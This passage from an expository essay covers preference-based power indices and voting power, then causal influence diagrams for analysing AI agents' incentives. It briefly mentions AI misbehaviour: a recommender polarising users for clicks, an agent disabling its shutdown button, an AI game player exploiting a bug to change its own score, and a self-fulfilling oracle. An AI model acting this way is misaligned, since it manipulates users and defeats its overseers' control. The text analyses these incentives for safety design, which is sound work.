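and take the average. Here v is the value of the expected outcome to the player whose power is in question, always judged by her actual preferences. The top line is how much worse the outcome would be for her if she acted on somebody else's wishes. The bottom line is how much worse it would be if she were a local dictator and did the same. Using her own utility as the unit makes it possible to apply the formula to outcomes such as treaties, which have no natural distance between them.

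In the paper's simplest example, player 1's ideal outcome is 1, player 2's is 2, and the status quo is 2.5. Each player's utility is minus the distance between the outcome and that player's ideal. Player 1 makes a single offer, and if player 2 refuses it, the status quo remains. The status quo is 0.5 from player 2's ideal, so he accepts any offer from 1.5 to 2.5. Player 1 offers 1.5, the closest of these to her ideal, and he accepts.

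For player 1, the calculation is:

- In the actual game the outcome is 1.5, which is worth −0.5 to her.
- If she wanted 2, she would offer 2 and he would accept. Judged by her actual preferences, that is worth −1.
- If both wanted 1, the outcome would be 1, worth 0 to her. If both wanted 2, it would be 2, worth −1.
- Her power is (−0.5 + 1) ÷ (0 + 1) = 0.5.

For player 2, the actual outcome is also worth −0.5. If he wanted 1, player 1 would offer 1 and he would accept, an outcome worth −1 by his actual preferences. Agreement on 2 is worth 0 to him and agreement on 1 is worth −1, so his power is also 0.5.

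The derivative gives a very different answer. If player 1 wanted 1.1, she would still offer 1.5, so her sensitivity is 0. If player 2 wanted 2.1, he would refuse anything below 1.7 and she would have to offer 1.7, so his sensitivity is 2. Yet player 1 has some influence, since the outcome would be 2 if she wanted 2.

These calculations assume that each player knows about any change in what the other wants. Suppose player 2 came to want 1 but player 1 didn't know. She would still offer 1.5, and he would accept it because it is better for him than 2.5. The outcome would stay the same, so the formula would give him a power of 0. If player 1 came to want 2, she could offer it whether or not he knew. *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* describes both letting the other players reconsider their strategies and holding those strategies fixed. A researcher has to decide which she means,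 just as she had to decide whether the government would learn that the corporate owner had changed his mind about taxes.

### Negative power and redundant vetoes

Power can be negative under Görlach and Motz's formula. Suppose three players want 0, 0.5 and 1. Player 1 makes an offer to player 2. If player 2 refuses, he and player 3 take turns making offers, and because both are very patient, they would settle halfway between their ideal points, at 0.75. Player 2 therefore accepts anything at least as good for him as 0.75, so player 1 offers 0.25.

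If player 3 had wanted 0.5, she and player 2 would have settled on 0.5, so player 1 would have had to offer 0.5 from the start. Since she actually wants 1, 0.5 is better for her than the actual outcome of 0.25. If she had wanted 0, the outcome would have stayed at 0.25. The two comparisons give −0.5 and 0, so her power is −0.25, while the other two players have 0.5 each. Her wanting 1 weakens player 2's fallback and so helps player 1. Nagel's definition would also count this dependence as power, but the formula's negative sign shows that it works against her.

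Another problem is that overdetermination can leave every player with a power of 0. Görlach and Motz don't force the scores to add up to 1, because the total indicates how much players prevent one another from affecting the outcome. Using an earlier version of the formula, Görlach and Motz (2023), in *A Generalized Measure of Bargaining Power, with an Application to EU Law-Making*, found a real case of overdetermination. They estimated a bargaining model from the EU's legislative proposals between 2009 and 2019. The European Parliament had more power than the Commission or the Council of Ministers had individually. But the Commission and the Council usually wanted similar things, so if one had dropped its veto, the other would still have blocked the change. Together they had far more influence than the Parliament, partly because the status quo suited them. Changing only one institution's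 preferences at a time would have made the Commission and the Council look weak.

### Having nearly all the cake and no power

Economists often measure bargaining power by a player's share of the gains. Görlach and Motz prove that their formula gives the same answer in games of dividing a fixed surplus, provided that none of the outcomes it compares wastes any of the surplus. They also give an example in which the two measures disagree completely.

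Two players divide a cake, and each wants as much of it as possible. With probability 0.9, player 1 gets the whole cake and the game ends. Otherwise, player 2 proposes a split, and if player 1 refuses it, neither gets anything. Player 2 proposes to keep everything, and player 1 accepts, since refusing wouldn't get her any cake either. She receives 0.9 of the cake on average, but she would receive the same if she wanted player 2 to have it all, so her power is 0.

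Player 2 has a power of 1, although he gets only a tenth of the cake on average. If he wanted player 1 to have the cake, she would always get all of it, just as she would if they both wanted her to have it. The lottery usually determines the outcome, but he controls everything that the players can affect. A player can therefore have a power of 1 in this formula even when the players together have little influence on the outcome.

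A cartel is a more practical example of how power differs from a share of the profits. Under Görlach and Motz's assumptions, a firm's power equals its profit in the cartel divided by the profit it would make as a monopolist. They consider three firms whose monopoly profits would be about 0.20, 0.16 and 0.12 because their costs differ. If each made 0.05 in the cartel, their shares would be equal, but their power would be about 0.25, 0.31 and 0.41. The least efficient firm would have done best relative to its monopoly profit, which might matter to a court dividing up the damages.

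Player 1's preferences can affect the outcome of the cake game, so the claim that they don't matter is a little too strong. Suppose she values her own share but also dislikes player 2 having cake, half as much as she likes having it herself. If he offered her a quarter, accepting would be worth 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.75 = −0.125 to her, so she would refuse and leave them both with nothing. Knowing this, he would offer her a third. The formula doesn't capture the effect of this kind of spite because it compares her actual preference only with his, and he isn't spiteful.

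In their model of a marriage, husband and wife each divide their time between a paid job and work at home. Both benefit from the work at home, but each keeps their own wages. If the wife's wage is low enough, she chooses to stay at home full time, which is also what her husband wants. Giving her his preferences wouldn't change her behaviour, so the formula assigns her a power of 0. But nobody in the model stops her from working. If she cared more about money, she would take a job, so by the ordinary dependence test she has complete power over how she spends her day.

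The invariance axiom makes such results unavoidable. *Mapping Power Relations* (2025) notes that Görlach and Motz choose the set of relevant preferences case by case and call it "intentionally vague". The vagueness doesn't affect their numbers, because the formula uses only preferences that some player in the game has, so it leaves out what would happen if a player wanted something that nobody in the game wants.

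### All the outcomes a player could bring about

The economist Ulysse Lojkine takes the opposite approach. Lojkine (2022), in *A general power index*, defines power as the effect on the equilibrium outcome of varying an agent's preferences. As Görlach and Motz describe his method, he collects all the outcomes that could result from any preference the agent might have, and measures the size of that set. For the committee members who wanted 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the three approaches give:

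| Member's ideal point | Sensitivity to a small change | Average from swapping preferences | Outcomes within reach | Size of that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.3 |

All three rank the median voter first, but only the last two give the other voters any power. The range also shows a limit on her power that her score of 1 does not. If she wanted 0.1, the committee would choose 0.2, because the other two would still want more than 0.1.

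Under Lojkine's method, the wife would count as having power over her own time. The method also connects power with freedom. A person who decides alone can bring about every option on her menu, and Lojkine reports that standard measures of freedom of choice are then a special case of his index. At the other extreme, one person in a competitive market has no power over the price, but Lojkine can still define a density of power, which is proportional to wealth under some assumptions. This seems a sensible way to describe people who each have a negligible effect but together have a large one.

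Görlach and Motz object that solving a game for every possible preference is usually impractical, so a researcher must limit which preferences to consider. The researcher must also decide how to measure the size of the set of outcomes, which is easy for tax rates but not for peace treaties. The set also doesn't show whether outcomes follow the agent's preferences or go against them. A leader whose followers always do the opposite of what she wants can bring about the same outcomes as one whose followers obey.

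### Where the voting indices come from

In a simple vote between yes and no, most of these complications disappear. Each player votes for the option she wants, so changing her preference changes her vote. Her power in that vote is 1 if this changes the result and 0 if it doesn't. The standard voting indices are averages of these values, and they differ in the probabilities they use for each combination of preferences.

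Suppose A has three votes, B has two and C has one, and a proposal needs four votes to pass. A decides the result unless B and C both oppose the proposal. B decides it only if A is in favour and C is against, and C decides it only if A is in favour and B is against. If each player is equally likely to want yes or no, independently of the others, the probabilities that A, B and C decide the result are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. These are their scores on the *Penrose–Banzhaf index*. B and C have equal power on this index, even though B has twice as many votes.

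The Shapley–Shubik index results from supposing that proposals vary in popularity. For each proposal, one first draws a probability at random between 0 and 1, and then lets every player favour it with that probability. The scores become 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. Both indices therefore measure dependence on preferences, even though they take no account of what the players actually want. Napel and Widgrén derive them as special cases of their approach, and so do Görlach and Motz and Lojkine. (Görlach and Motz need an extra rule for unanimous votes, for which their formula is undefined.)

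### Votes that influence other votes

The philosophers Claus Beisbart and Luc Bovens interpret an index of this kind as the probability that the result would have been different if the player had voted differently. In *How to make a difference* (2009), they argue that the usual method evaluates this counterfactual wrongly because it changes one vote and keeps all the others the same.

Suppose A, B and C decide by majority, and B always copies A. All three have voted no. If we change only A's vote, the result is still no. But if A had voted yes, B would have followed her and the proposal would have passed. The usual method changes only A's vote, so it leaves out her influence on B, much as the mayor's direct effect on spending left out her influence on the finance director. Beisbart and Bovens want to measure the total effect, which includes that influence.

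In a more realistic version, B votes the same way as A 90 per cent of the time, and C votes independently. Each voter is as likely to vote yes as no. The usual method gives A a power of 0.5, the probability that B and C disagree, but Beisbart and Bovens calculate 0.9. B's power remains 0.5, because A doesn't react to him. C's is only 0.1, because he decides the result only when A and B disagree. B's habit of following A therefore raises her power and lowers C's, although the voting rule is the same.

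If A has no influence on the others, her power is the same under both methods, even if the votes are correlated. A and B might agree 90 per cent of the time because they went to the same school. Changing A's vote would not change B's, so her power is the probability that B and C disagree. If C votes independently, that probability is still 0.5. It would be 0.1 only if C agreed with B just as often as A does.

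Knowing how often A and B agree isn't enough to determine what would have happened in a particular vote. B may copy A on most issues, vote yes on some and no on others regardless of A, and occasionally vote against her. Many mixtures of these habits would produce 90 per cent agreement. If all three have just voted no, the probability that a yes from A would have changed the result ranges from 0.89 to 1 depending on the mixture, although her power averaged over all votes is 0.9 in every case.

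Bovens and Beisbart (2011), in *Measuring voting power for dependent voters through causal models*, also calculate power from probabilities of counterfactuals. Their 2009 measure counts any change in the result, including cases where A switches to yes and so many people react against her that the result becomes no. Like Nagel's definition, it measures dependence rather than tracking. It varies A's vote instead of her preference, which makes no difference as long as she votes for what she wants.

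### Does a measure of power need preferences at all?

In *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, Braham and Holler treat power as a generic ability that lies in the game form. They argue that if a player's score changes merely because her preferences have changed, the index must be measuring something other than her ability. Braham adds that giving up the idea of a generic ability would mean giving up power as a potential, and he doesn't see what else power could be. Miller (2007), in *Power in Game Forms*, also thinks that game forms are the right way to represent voting procedures and constitutions.

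The bargaining game with a status quo of 2.5 illustrates Napel and Widgrén's reply that a player's power also depends on what the others want. The rules allow player 2 to refuse every offer, so player 1 can bring about 1.5 only because player 2 would rather accept it than keep the status quo. If player 2 wanted 2.5 instead, he would refuse anything less, and player 1 could only leave the status quo in place, even though the game form would be the same.

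Napel and Widgrén also argue that measuring an ability takes more than showing that it exists. Some kinds of salt dissolve more easily than others, and plutonium is far more dangerous than the radioactive xenon that hospitals use to examine patients' lungs, although both can cause cancer. Measuring a player's power similarly requires combining the situations in which she could make a difference. They would give more weight to likely situations and none to those that rational players would never let happen.

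A further objection concerns people who can't bring themselves to do something. Braham and Holler would remove "take the lift" from the options of a person with a phobia of lifts, but not from those of somebody who always takes the stairs for exercise. Napel and Widgrén answer that a strong dislike can gradually become a phobia, so there is no clear point at which to remove the option. They quote David Hume, who felt as safe from an armed enemy who feared the magistrate as from one in chains. This is a good argument against treating all physical limits as part of the rules and all mental ones as irrelevant. It has less force if the claim of power specifies which preferences it covers, as with the judge who could not want mercy.

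The dispute is easier to assess if we separate three ways preferences can enter a measure of power. One is the value a player places on the actual outcome. Braham and Holler are right that this isn't power. Napel and Widgrén agree, and they suspect that the index of Steunenberg and his colleagues, which gives players higher scores for getting what they like, discredited all preference-based measures.

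Using hypothetical preferences is also less controversial than it looks, because asking what would happen if a player wanted each outcome in turn is one way to find out what she is able to do. It often gives the same answer as varying her actions. In simple votes, averaging over preferences gives the same indices that Braham and Holler defend.

Braham and Holler's underlying disagreement with Napel and Widgrén is over the preferences of the other players. Braham and Holler ask what the rules allow a player to do, while Napel and Widgrén ask what she can do given how the others would respond. Neither answer can replace the other. A player who could get her way only if her opponents acted against their own interests has an ability under the rules, but she is unlikely to succeed.

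A player's actual preference can also matter, because other people respond to it. Napel and Widgrén's example is Muammar Gaddafi, then the ruler of Libya. What he could buy with his oil money depended partly on what foreign governments thought he wanted to do with imported chemicals and engineering parts. Braham and Holler could answer that his preferences merely changed his abilities. An athlete may be strong because she wanted to train, but we can measure her strength without knowing what she wants.

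That answer works for options that stay open when a player decides to use them. But suppose foreign suppliers sell a ruler chemicals only because they know he wants fertiliser, and would stop if he came to want weapons. He can buy the chemicals now, so a list of his present options would include making weapons. If he wanted weapons and the suppliers knew it, he could no longer make them. He has the power to make weapons only if he can keep his change of mind secret until the chemicals arrive.

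## Finding an AI agent's incentives in a causal diagram

The designers of an AI system choose its objective and its inputs, so they know a lot about the structure of its decisions even when they can't put numbers on it. They may know that a recommender's posts affect its users' opinions, but not by how much. That is too little information to solve a game, but *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how much they can still work out from the arrows of a causal graph. Goldman and Nagel vary what an agent wants, while this analysis keeps the agent's objective fixed. It identifies what the agent would gain by knowing or influencing, and what its best decision would respond to.

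### Drawing the diagram

A *causal influence diagram* is a causal graph without loops, with three kinds of node. The *decision node*, usually drawn as a rectangle, is what the agent chooses. A *utility node*, usually drawn as an octagon, is something the agent's objective rewards. The remaining nodes are ordinary variables. An arrow into the decision node means that the agent observes that variable before it chooses. People originally used influence diagrams to make better decisions, but Everitt and his co-authors use them to predict what a trained system will do.

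In their first example, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. It wants accurate predictions but doesn't want the model to treat people differently because of race or gender. The diagram has these arrows:

- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- high school → predicted grade
- gender → predicted grade
- predicted grade → accuracy

In this invented case, the predicted grade is the decision and accuracy is the utility. Race affects which school a student attends, and gender has no effect on grades.

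The second example is a system that chooses posts to show a user and gets its reward from clicks:

- original opinions → model of the user's opinions → posts
- original opinions → influenced opinions → clicks
- posts → influenced opinions
- posts → clicks

Here the posts are the decision and the clicks are the utility. The designers want posts that suit users' interests, but they don't want the system to make clicks more predictable by polarising users.

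A full model consists of the diagram, an equation for every node except the decision, and probabilities for the background factors that the diagram leaves out. The agent supplies the decision's equation by adopting a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action based on what the agent observes. The result is an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions work as they did for the bridge committee. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility, and several policies may be optimal.

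### What the agent would gain by knowing

A variable X has *value of information* if

best expected utility when the agent observes X > best expected utility when it doesn't

In other words, the agent could do better if it knew X before deciding. The definition covers only variables that the decision doesn't affect, because the agent can't observe the consequences of a decision before making it.

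Suppose half the applicants come from Hill School, where 80 per cent go on to get high grades, and half from Lake School, where 30 per cent do. A model given each applicant's school predicts high grades for Hill and low grades for Lake, and is right (80 + 70) ÷ 2 = 75 per cent of the time. Without the school, the best it can do is predict high grades for everyone, which is right 55 per cent of the time. Including the school therefore raises the model's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

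Without such numbers, one has to check whether information about the utility could reach the agent through X. Information can travel along a path in either direction, whichever way the arrows point, but what the agent already knows can block it:

- In a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), information passes between A and C unless the agent knows B.
- In a collider (A → B ← C), information passes only if the agent knows B or something that B affects. A burglar and an earthquake can both set off an alarm, so once it has rung, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely.

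What the agent knows *d-separates* two variables if it blocks every path between them. A graph admits value of information for X if and only if the decision affects at least one utility node that is not d-separated from X by the decision and the agent's other observations.

The high school passes this test because it affects accuracy through education and grade, neither of which the model observes. Gender's only arrow goes to the predicted grade, and from there information could continue to accuracy or back through the high school. Gender fails because the test treats both the prediction and the high school as known, which blocks both routes. Race fails too, because it affects the grade only through the school, which the model observes.

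An observation that fails the test is *nonrequisite*. Everitt and colleagues prove that some optimal policy ignores all such observations, so one can delete the arrows from them to the decision. They call the resulting graph the *minimal reduction*. In the grade example, this deletes only the arrow from gender to the predicted grade.

The graphical test lets us delete several observations at once without losing information they share. If two thermometers always agree, either one is useless to somebody who has the other, but throwing away both would lose the information they give about the temperature. The test keeps both because each thermometer has its own arrow from the temperature, which the other's reading doesn't block.

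### What the best decision reacts to

Let D be the agent's decision in some set of circumstances, and D_x the decision it would make in the same circumstances if somebody set X to x. X has a *response incentive* if, for every optimal policy, there are some circumstances and some value x for which

D_x ≠ D

An agent can't pursue its objective optimally without reacting to some change in X. Its policy stays the same when an intervention changes X, so the agent can decide differently only because it observes something different.

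A graph admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a path that follows the arrows from X to the decision. In the reduced graph, such a path runs from race through high school to the prediction. The model never observes an applicant's race, but if race had been different, the school and therefore the prediction might have been different too. The reduced graph has no such path from gender.

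A variable has a response incentive only if every optimal policy responds to it. Suppose exactly half the students from a third school get high grades. A model could then predict high grades for the women from that school and low grades for the men without losing accuracy. This policy is optimal and responds to gender, but gender has no response incentive because another optimal policy ignores it.

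This distinction connects response incentives to *counterfactual fairness*, a standard under which a decision is unfair if changing somebody's race or gender would change it. The designers of the standard showed that a decision can violate it only if the attribute affects the decision, directly or indirectly, as both race and gender do in the grade example. Everitt and his co-authors prove that all optimal policies are unfair in this sense exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. All of the university's optimal policies are therefore unfair about race, while they can be unfair about gender but don't all have to be.

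The university can remove the incentive by hiding applicants' schools from the model. With the numbers above, accuracy would fall from 75 to 55 per cent. Race would also gain value of information, because it would help predict the hidden school. The model could not respond to race as long as none of its inputs depended on race. But if an applicant's postcode were later added as an input, and race affected where people live, the problem would return.

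Response incentives also can't distinguish some cases that value of information can. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) discuss a case at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. They imagine two universities that both consider an applicant's choice of department. One does so to fit the right number of students into each department. The other secretly wants to change the balance of men and women, and uses the choice of department as a clue to gender. Gender affects admissions along the same path in both cases, so both graphs admit a response incentive on gender. But only the second university would gain from knowing an applicant's gender in addition to their choice of department.

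In other settings a response incentive is just what designers want, for example on the button that shuts a system down.

### What the agent would gain by controlling

X has *value of control* if

best expected utility when the agent chooses its policy and the equation for X > best expected utility when it chooses only its policy

X has value of control if the agent would gain from choosing X's equation, even if it can't actually do so. The new equation can use only the inputs that X already has. A graph admits value of control for X if and only if the minimal reduction contains a path that follows the arrows from X to a utility node.

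Choosing an equation is more powerful than forcing a variable to take one value. The 2019 paper describes a system that recommends how many calories a user should eat, based on the step count from a fitness tracker. Suppose the user is active on half of all days, the tracker correctly identifies 70 per cent of both active and inactive days, and the recommendation scores 1 if it suits the day and 0 if it doesn't. The system's best policy is to trust the tracker, for an average score of 0.7. The results of changing the step count are:

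- If somebody fixes the reading at "active", it contains no information, and the best average score falls to 0.5. Fixing it at "inactive" has the same effect.
- If new firmware makes the reading always correct, the score rises to 1.

The step count therefore has a value of control of 0.3, although fixing it at either value would make things worse. Value of control can't be negative, because the agent can keep the old equation.

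This example also shows that a path to the utility can go through the decision. Everitt and colleagues call the reason for controlling the step count *indirect*, because a better step count helps only by improving the recommendation. Physical activity affects fitness without going through the recommendation, so the system has a *direct* reason to control it. An estimate of walking distance that the app calculates from the step count has no value of control, because it adds no information beyond the step count and the minimal reduction therefore removes its arrow to the decision.

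Observing a variable can reveal something about its causes, but changing it can't affect them, so a variable may have value of information without value of control. Dirty gym clothes are evidence that the user has exercised, but getting them dirty in some other way won't make the user fitter. A variable can also have value of control without value of information. If the system already knows everything about the tracker's firmware, it learns nothing useful from facts about the engineer who wrote it, but a better engineer would have produced a better tracker.

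In the grade example, everything except gender has value of control. If the model could choose students' grades, it could give everyone the same grade and predict it perfectly. It may seem strange to apply value of control to a grade predictor, which can't change anyone's grade.

### What the agent gains through its own decision

An *instrumental control incentive* restricts the question to variables that the agent's decision can actually affect. Let U be the agent's utility, X_d the value that X would take if the decision were d, and U_(X_d) the utility if X took that value but the decision affected everything else as it normally does. X has an instrumental control incentive, given what the agent observes, if for every optimal policy there is some d for which

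expected U_(X_d) ≠ expected U

Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this in *Incentives from a causal perspective* by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it through all other paths. If changing only the first copy would change the agent's utility, the incentive is present. That change in utility is the same kind of quantity as the mayor's indirect effect on spending through her finance director.

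Suppose the recommender can show a user calm or angry posts. Angry posts make the user angry, and the click rates are:

| | User stays calm | User becomes angry |
|---|---|---|
| Calm posts | 40% | 40% |
| Angry posts | 30% | 60% |

When the recommender shows calm posts, the user stays calm and the click rate is 40 per cent. Angry posts raise it to 60 per cent, so the best policy is to show them. If the recommender showed angry posts but the user had the opinions he would have had after calm ones, the click rate would be only 30 per cent. This 30-point drop means the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. If angry posts didn't affect his opinions, calm posts would get more clicks.

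A graph admits this incentive on X if and only if a path following the arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility node, or ends at X if X is itself a utility node. You don't need to delete useless observations first, because they have arrows into the decision, and in a graph without loops, a path that leaves the decision can't return to it.

For the ordinary variables in the two examples, the four criteria give these results:

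| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gender | No | No | No | No |
| High school | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Education | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Grade | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Original opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model of the user's opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
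| Influenced opinions | Not defined | No | Yes | Yes |

The designers can't easily stop posts from affecting opinions, but they can stop opinions from affecting the reward. Everitt and his co-authors suggest rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks, which a separate model calculates from the user's original opinions. The diagram then has no path from the influenced opinions to the utility, so the incentive to influence them disappears. In the numerical example, the predicted click rate would be 40 per cent for calm posts and 30 per cent for angry ones, so the recommender would show calm posts and the company would lose a third of its clicks.

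The prediction must not include the effects of earlier posts on the user. If the company retrained its model on users who had already seen months of angry posts, their changed opinions would again affect the reward, this time through the model's predictions. The designers could instead train the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if it were the only one a user saw.

Even without the incentive, the best posts under the new objective may change the user's opinions as a side effect. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, therefore adds *impact incentives*, which cover an agent's influence on a variable whether or not that influence helps the agent. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, also warn that an incentive to control one variable may lead to the same decisions as an incentive to control another. For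 example, a recommender with no incentive to influence users' opinions might behave as if it had one because it gains by influencing their moods.

The definition is also broader than its name suggests, because it requires only that the two utilities differ. Suppose that a calm user would click on 60 per cent of angry posts and an angry user on only 50 per cent. The recommender would still show angry posts, since calm posts get 40 per cent. Its influence on the user's opinions now lowers its click rate by 10 percentage points, but the definition still counts this as an instrumental control incentive. It is perhaps better to describe such an incentive as showing that the agent's effect on X changes its utility. Choosing a decision because of that effect is a narrower condition, closer to what we normally call intention.

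### What the graph can and can't settle

A graph *admits* an incentive if at least one model with the graph's arrows has that incentive. This is much weaker than saying that the model of a particular system has it.

Suppose that 80 per cent of Hill's students and 60 per cent of Lake's get high grades. The best policy is now to predict high grades for everyone, which is right 70 per cent of the time whether or not the model has the school as an input. The school is still evidence about the grade, but it never changes the best prediction. So with these numbers, the high school has no value of information and race has no response incentive. The arrows are the same as before, so the graph still admits both.

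The criteria are therefore most useful for ruling incentives out. If the graph doesn't admit an incentive, no choice of equations or probabilities can produce it. If the graph does admit one, it is worth checking the equations and probabilities to see whether the incentive is actually present.

The 2021 paper proves that all four criteria are *sound*, meaning that they never rule out an incentive that exists in some model with the given graph, and *complete*, meaning that no other test based on the arrows alone could rule out more. For instrumental control, the proof of completeness uses a simple model. Along any one path from the decision through X to a utility node, each variable copies the one before it, and everything else is set to 0. The agent's utility then equals its decision, so the best decision is 1. If X took the value it would have had under a decision of 0, the utility would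 fall to 0. So every graph with such a path has at least one model with the incentive.

### Why every arrow has to be causal

Two diagrams can fit the same data perfectly and still imply different incentives, as different diagrams of the mayor and her finance director fitted the same budgets. Everitt and colleagues show this with two pairs of diagrams.

The diagrams in the first pair differ in whether X affects the utility. Suppose an agent can set a dial to 0 or 1, and a pump runs at the speed on the dial. The agent's reward equals the pump's speed in the first diagram and the number on the dial in the second. The dial setting, the pump's speed and the reward are equal whatever policy the agent follows, so we can't tell the diagrams apart from any record of its behaviour. If an engineer slowed the pump without touching the dial, the reward would fall only in the first diagram, so the agent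 has an instrumental control incentive on the pump only in that diagram. If the pump can also run at speed 2, which the dial doesn't offer, the pump has value of control only in the first diagram.

The second pair of diagrams differs in the direction of one arrow upstream of the decision. In the first diagram, a dispatcher orders a robot to one of two doors and a screen displays the order. In the second, the screen shows a door at random and the dispatcher writes it down as the order. The robot gets a reward in both cases for going to the door on the screen, so the order, the screen and the robot's choice all match. But changing the order would send the robot to the other door only in the first diagram, where the order determines what the screen displays, so the order has a response incentive only in that diagram.

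Some earlier work on influence diagrams required the arrows to be causal only for variables that the decision affects. Both diagrams in each pair meet this weaker requirement, which is why Everitt and his co-authors insist that the whole diagram be causal.

### The changing names

The names of these concepts changed between 2019 and 2021, so papers only a year or two apart can be confusing to read together:

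| Question about a variable | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the agent gain by observing it? | Observation incentive | | Value of information |
| Would the agent gain by controlling it? | Intervention incentive | | Value of control |
| Must an optimal decision react to it? | | Response incentive | Response incentive |
| Does the decision affect utility through it? | | Control incentive | Instrumental control incentive |

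In 2020 the definitions changed as well as the names. Carey and colleagues objected that the 2019 definitions include things the agent cannot do. A chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, and a pilot with a broken altimeter would still have an observation incentive for his altitude. The new definitions cover only what an agent can respond to or influence. The 2021 paper kept both sets of definitions and gave the older pair the names decision theorists had long used for them.

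The difference matters for a proposal by the researcher Stuart Armstrong to make question-answering systems safer. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may panic and make the prediction come true. A system rewarded for correct answers could exploit this. Armstrong's solution is to toss a coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer, but the system's reward is always 0. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system gets its reward once the correct answer is known.

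The 2019 paper says that on tails the system still has an incentive to influence the world, but no way to do so. In the 2021 terminology, the state of the world then has value of control but no instrumental control incentive. On heads, the state of the world has neither, because nothing can affect the reward.

### Several decisions and several agents

All four criteria assume a single decision. This is enough for the grade predictor, but many systems make a series of decisions or interact with other agents. *Incentives from a causal perspective* describes two ways to get around this limitation, both with drawbacks.

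One option is to treat the agent's whole policy as a single decision. This works only when there is one agent, and it doesn't show which of the agent's decisions an incentive belongs to. The other option is to analyse one decision and assume that the policies for all the others stay fixed, which is safe only if nothing else adapts to the change in question. Other agents usually do adapt. If a poker player's opponents find out that she can see their cards, they will bet more cautiously, and she may win less than she would have without the extra information.

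The single-decision criterion can be misleading when applied to some reinforcement learning systems. These systems consist of a *critic*, which learns to predict the reward an action will bring, and an *actor*, which chooses actions the critic scores highly. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and the diagram has no path from the actor's decision through the state of the world to that score, so by this criterion the actor has no instrumental control incentive on the state. But the critic learns which actions lead to rewarding states and scores them highly, so the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state.

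Later work has partly relaxed the limit to one decision. According to the Causal Incentives Working Group, a 2022 paper by Chris van Merwijk, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt gives a complete criterion for value of information when one agent makes several decisions. It applies if the agent remembers enough at each decision of what it knew earlier. In 2024, Carey took a step towards covering forgetful agents by showing that in many graphs where the best existing test can't prove an observation useless, the observation can be useful. But his complete criteria for response, instrumental control and impact incentives still cover only one decision.

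In 2023, Lewis Hammond and colleagues introduced *structural causal games*, which model several agents. Carey describes them as a single framework for causal and game-theoretic reasoning, and the Oxford thesis *Causality and strategic reasoning* presents them as an extension of Pearl's causal models to games. Researchers can use them to ask what would happen after an intervention when the other players respond strategically.

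The assumption that the agent is optimal has changed less. It lets researchers ignore how a system works inside, but real systems may fall short of the best policy. A poorly trained recommender might never learn that angry posts get more clicks. A grade predictor might use gender because of an accident in its training data, even though some optimal policy ignores gender. Carey still defines response incentives by what optimal agents do, and his thesis contains no experiments on AI systems. The criteria also don't show how strong an incentive is, or whether an agent responds in the right way. An agent that disables its shutdown button when somebody reaches for it still counts as responding to that person.

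The analysis also depends on having the right diagram. Designers know some of the arrows because they chose the inputs and the objective, but the claim that gender doesn't affect grades is empirical and could be wrong. A missing arrow is especially dangerous because the criteria can rule out an incentive when the diagram shows no path. Value of control can help because it identifies variables that an agent would benefit from influencing if it found a way that the designers had overlooked. In 2014, somebody showed that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game could make it run arbitrary code. An AI player could in principle use the same trick to change its own score, and few designers would have thought to include that path in the diagram.

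## Testing whether an AI's actions follow a person's wants

A causal influence diagram can include what a person wants as a variable. Changing that variable from outside shows whether the person has power over the outcome, which is Goldman and Nagel's question, and whether an AI agent's decision responds to what she wants. The two answers are often but not always the same.

Take a traveller whose assistant books her seat. On each trip she wants either the window (option 1) or the aisle (option 0). The assistant can't observe what she wants, but it has a signal, a guess based on her recent messages, which is right 80 per cent of the time whichever seat she wants. Its reward is 1 if the seat matches her want and 0 if it doesn't. The diagram has these arrows:

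- want → signal → seat
- want → reward
- seat → reward

The seat is both the assistant's decision and the outcome. If she wants each seat on half her trips, the assistant's best policy is to follow the signal, and she gets the seat she wants 80 per cent of the time. To measure her power, set her want from outside and see how the chance of a window seat changes:

- if she wants the window, the chance is 0.8
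- if she wants the aisle, the chance is 0.2
- the dependence on her want is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

Her want also has a response incentive, because every optimal policy follows the signal and the signal changes with what she wants.

The figure of 0.6 is an average. As with the voter who usually copied another voter, it doesn't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion.

### When the assistant can ignore her

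Now suppose she wants the window on 90 of every 100 trips and the aisle on the other 10. The signal wrongly points to the aisle on 18 of the 90 window trips and correctly points to it on 8 of the 10 aisle trips. So when the signal points to the aisle, she still wants the window on 18 trips out of 26, or 69 per cent. The assistant does best by ignoring the signal and always booking the window.

She now gets the seat she wants 90 per cent of the time, up from 80. But she would still get the window if she wanted the aisle, so the dependence of her seat on her want is 0 and her success is luck. Her want also has no response incentive, although the graph has the same arrows as before and still admits one.

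In general, the assistant follows the signal only if it is right more often than she wants her usual seat. It would follow a better signal that was right 95 per cent of the time. Her success would then rise from 0.9 to 0.95, which a company that tracked only customer satisfaction would hardly notice, but the dependence would rise from 0 to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

As with the property developers, the answer also depends on timing. One unusual wish doesn't affect the booking. But if she came to want the aisle on 90 per cent of trips and the company retrained the assistant on her new habits, the assistant would always book the aisle.

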